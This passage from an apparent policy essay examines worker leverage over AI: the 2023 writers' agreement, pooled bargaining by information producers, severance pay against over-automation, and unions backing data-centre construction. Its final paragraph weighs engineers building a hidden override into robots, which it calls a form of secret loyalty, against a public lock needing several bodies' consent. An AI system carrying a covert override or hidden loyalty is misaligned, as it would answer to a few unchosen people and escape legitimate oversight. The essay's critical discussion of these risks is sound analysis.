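American film and television writers won rules on AI after their 2023 strike. Under the agreement, as described in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), studios cannot make writers use AI and must tell them if material they are given was generated by AI. The agreement left open whether studios may train models on writers' past work. The review finds that such protections still cover only a minority of workers.

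*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes extending bargaining to everyone who produces information that AI companies use, including journalists, researchers and artists. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so a single producer can rarely charge much for it. Producers would instead pool their rights and let trusted organisations negotiate for them. Governments would have to make clear that this does not break competition law. The organisations could bargain over pay and over how companies use the resulting AI. Influence over how AI is used would be closer to political power than anything the building trades have won.

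How long producers could keep this leverage depends on what they supply. A company that has trained a model on a novelist's books can keep using the model, so its dependence on the novelist was one-time. But it needs reporters for as long as its customers want current news. Producers of finished work would therefore need to secure lasting terms before training, while producers of new information could negotiate repeatedly.

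Bargaining at one company can also leave out people elsewhere. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. Dismissed workers spend less, which hurts other firms. The firm that dismisses them ignores most of that harm, so it automates too much. If its workers negotiate severance pay, automation becomes more expensive and the firm does less of it. In the model, severance pay solves the whole problem only if it fully replaces the income the workers lose. An agreement among all the firms could also solve it, but there are too many firms to negotiate one.

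### Leverage used for narrow or harmful ends

The building trades have political power, and they have often used it on the side of data-centre owners. Plautz reports that union opposition helped defeat bills to regulate data centres in Illinois and Pennsylvania in 2026. In Colorado, the sponsor of a bill with clean-energy requirements added tax incentives to win the unions over, but they still opposed the bill and she withdrew it. Unions in Maine stopped supporting a bill to study restrictions after legislators added a temporary ban on new sites, and the governor vetoed the bill.

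These unions are serving the members who pay them. Construction workers move from one temporary job to the next, so a ban on new sites threatens next year's income. But protecting the supply of new sites may also speed up the construction of machines that could one day make the same workers unnecessary. Workers can use leverage for even more partisan ends, as Venezuelan oil workers did when they tried to force out an elected president.

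Engineers could seek more lasting control by building a hidden override into the robots they make. The override might keep working long after the owner had dismissed them and stopped honouring their contracts. But it would also let a few engineers direct an army nobody had chosen them to command, which is the kind of secret loyalty that Davidson and his co-authors fear. A publicly known lock that opened only when several independent bodies agreed, such as a court and a legislature, could limit the owner without putting the engineers in charge. The engineers would have to insist on the lock before they handed over the robots.
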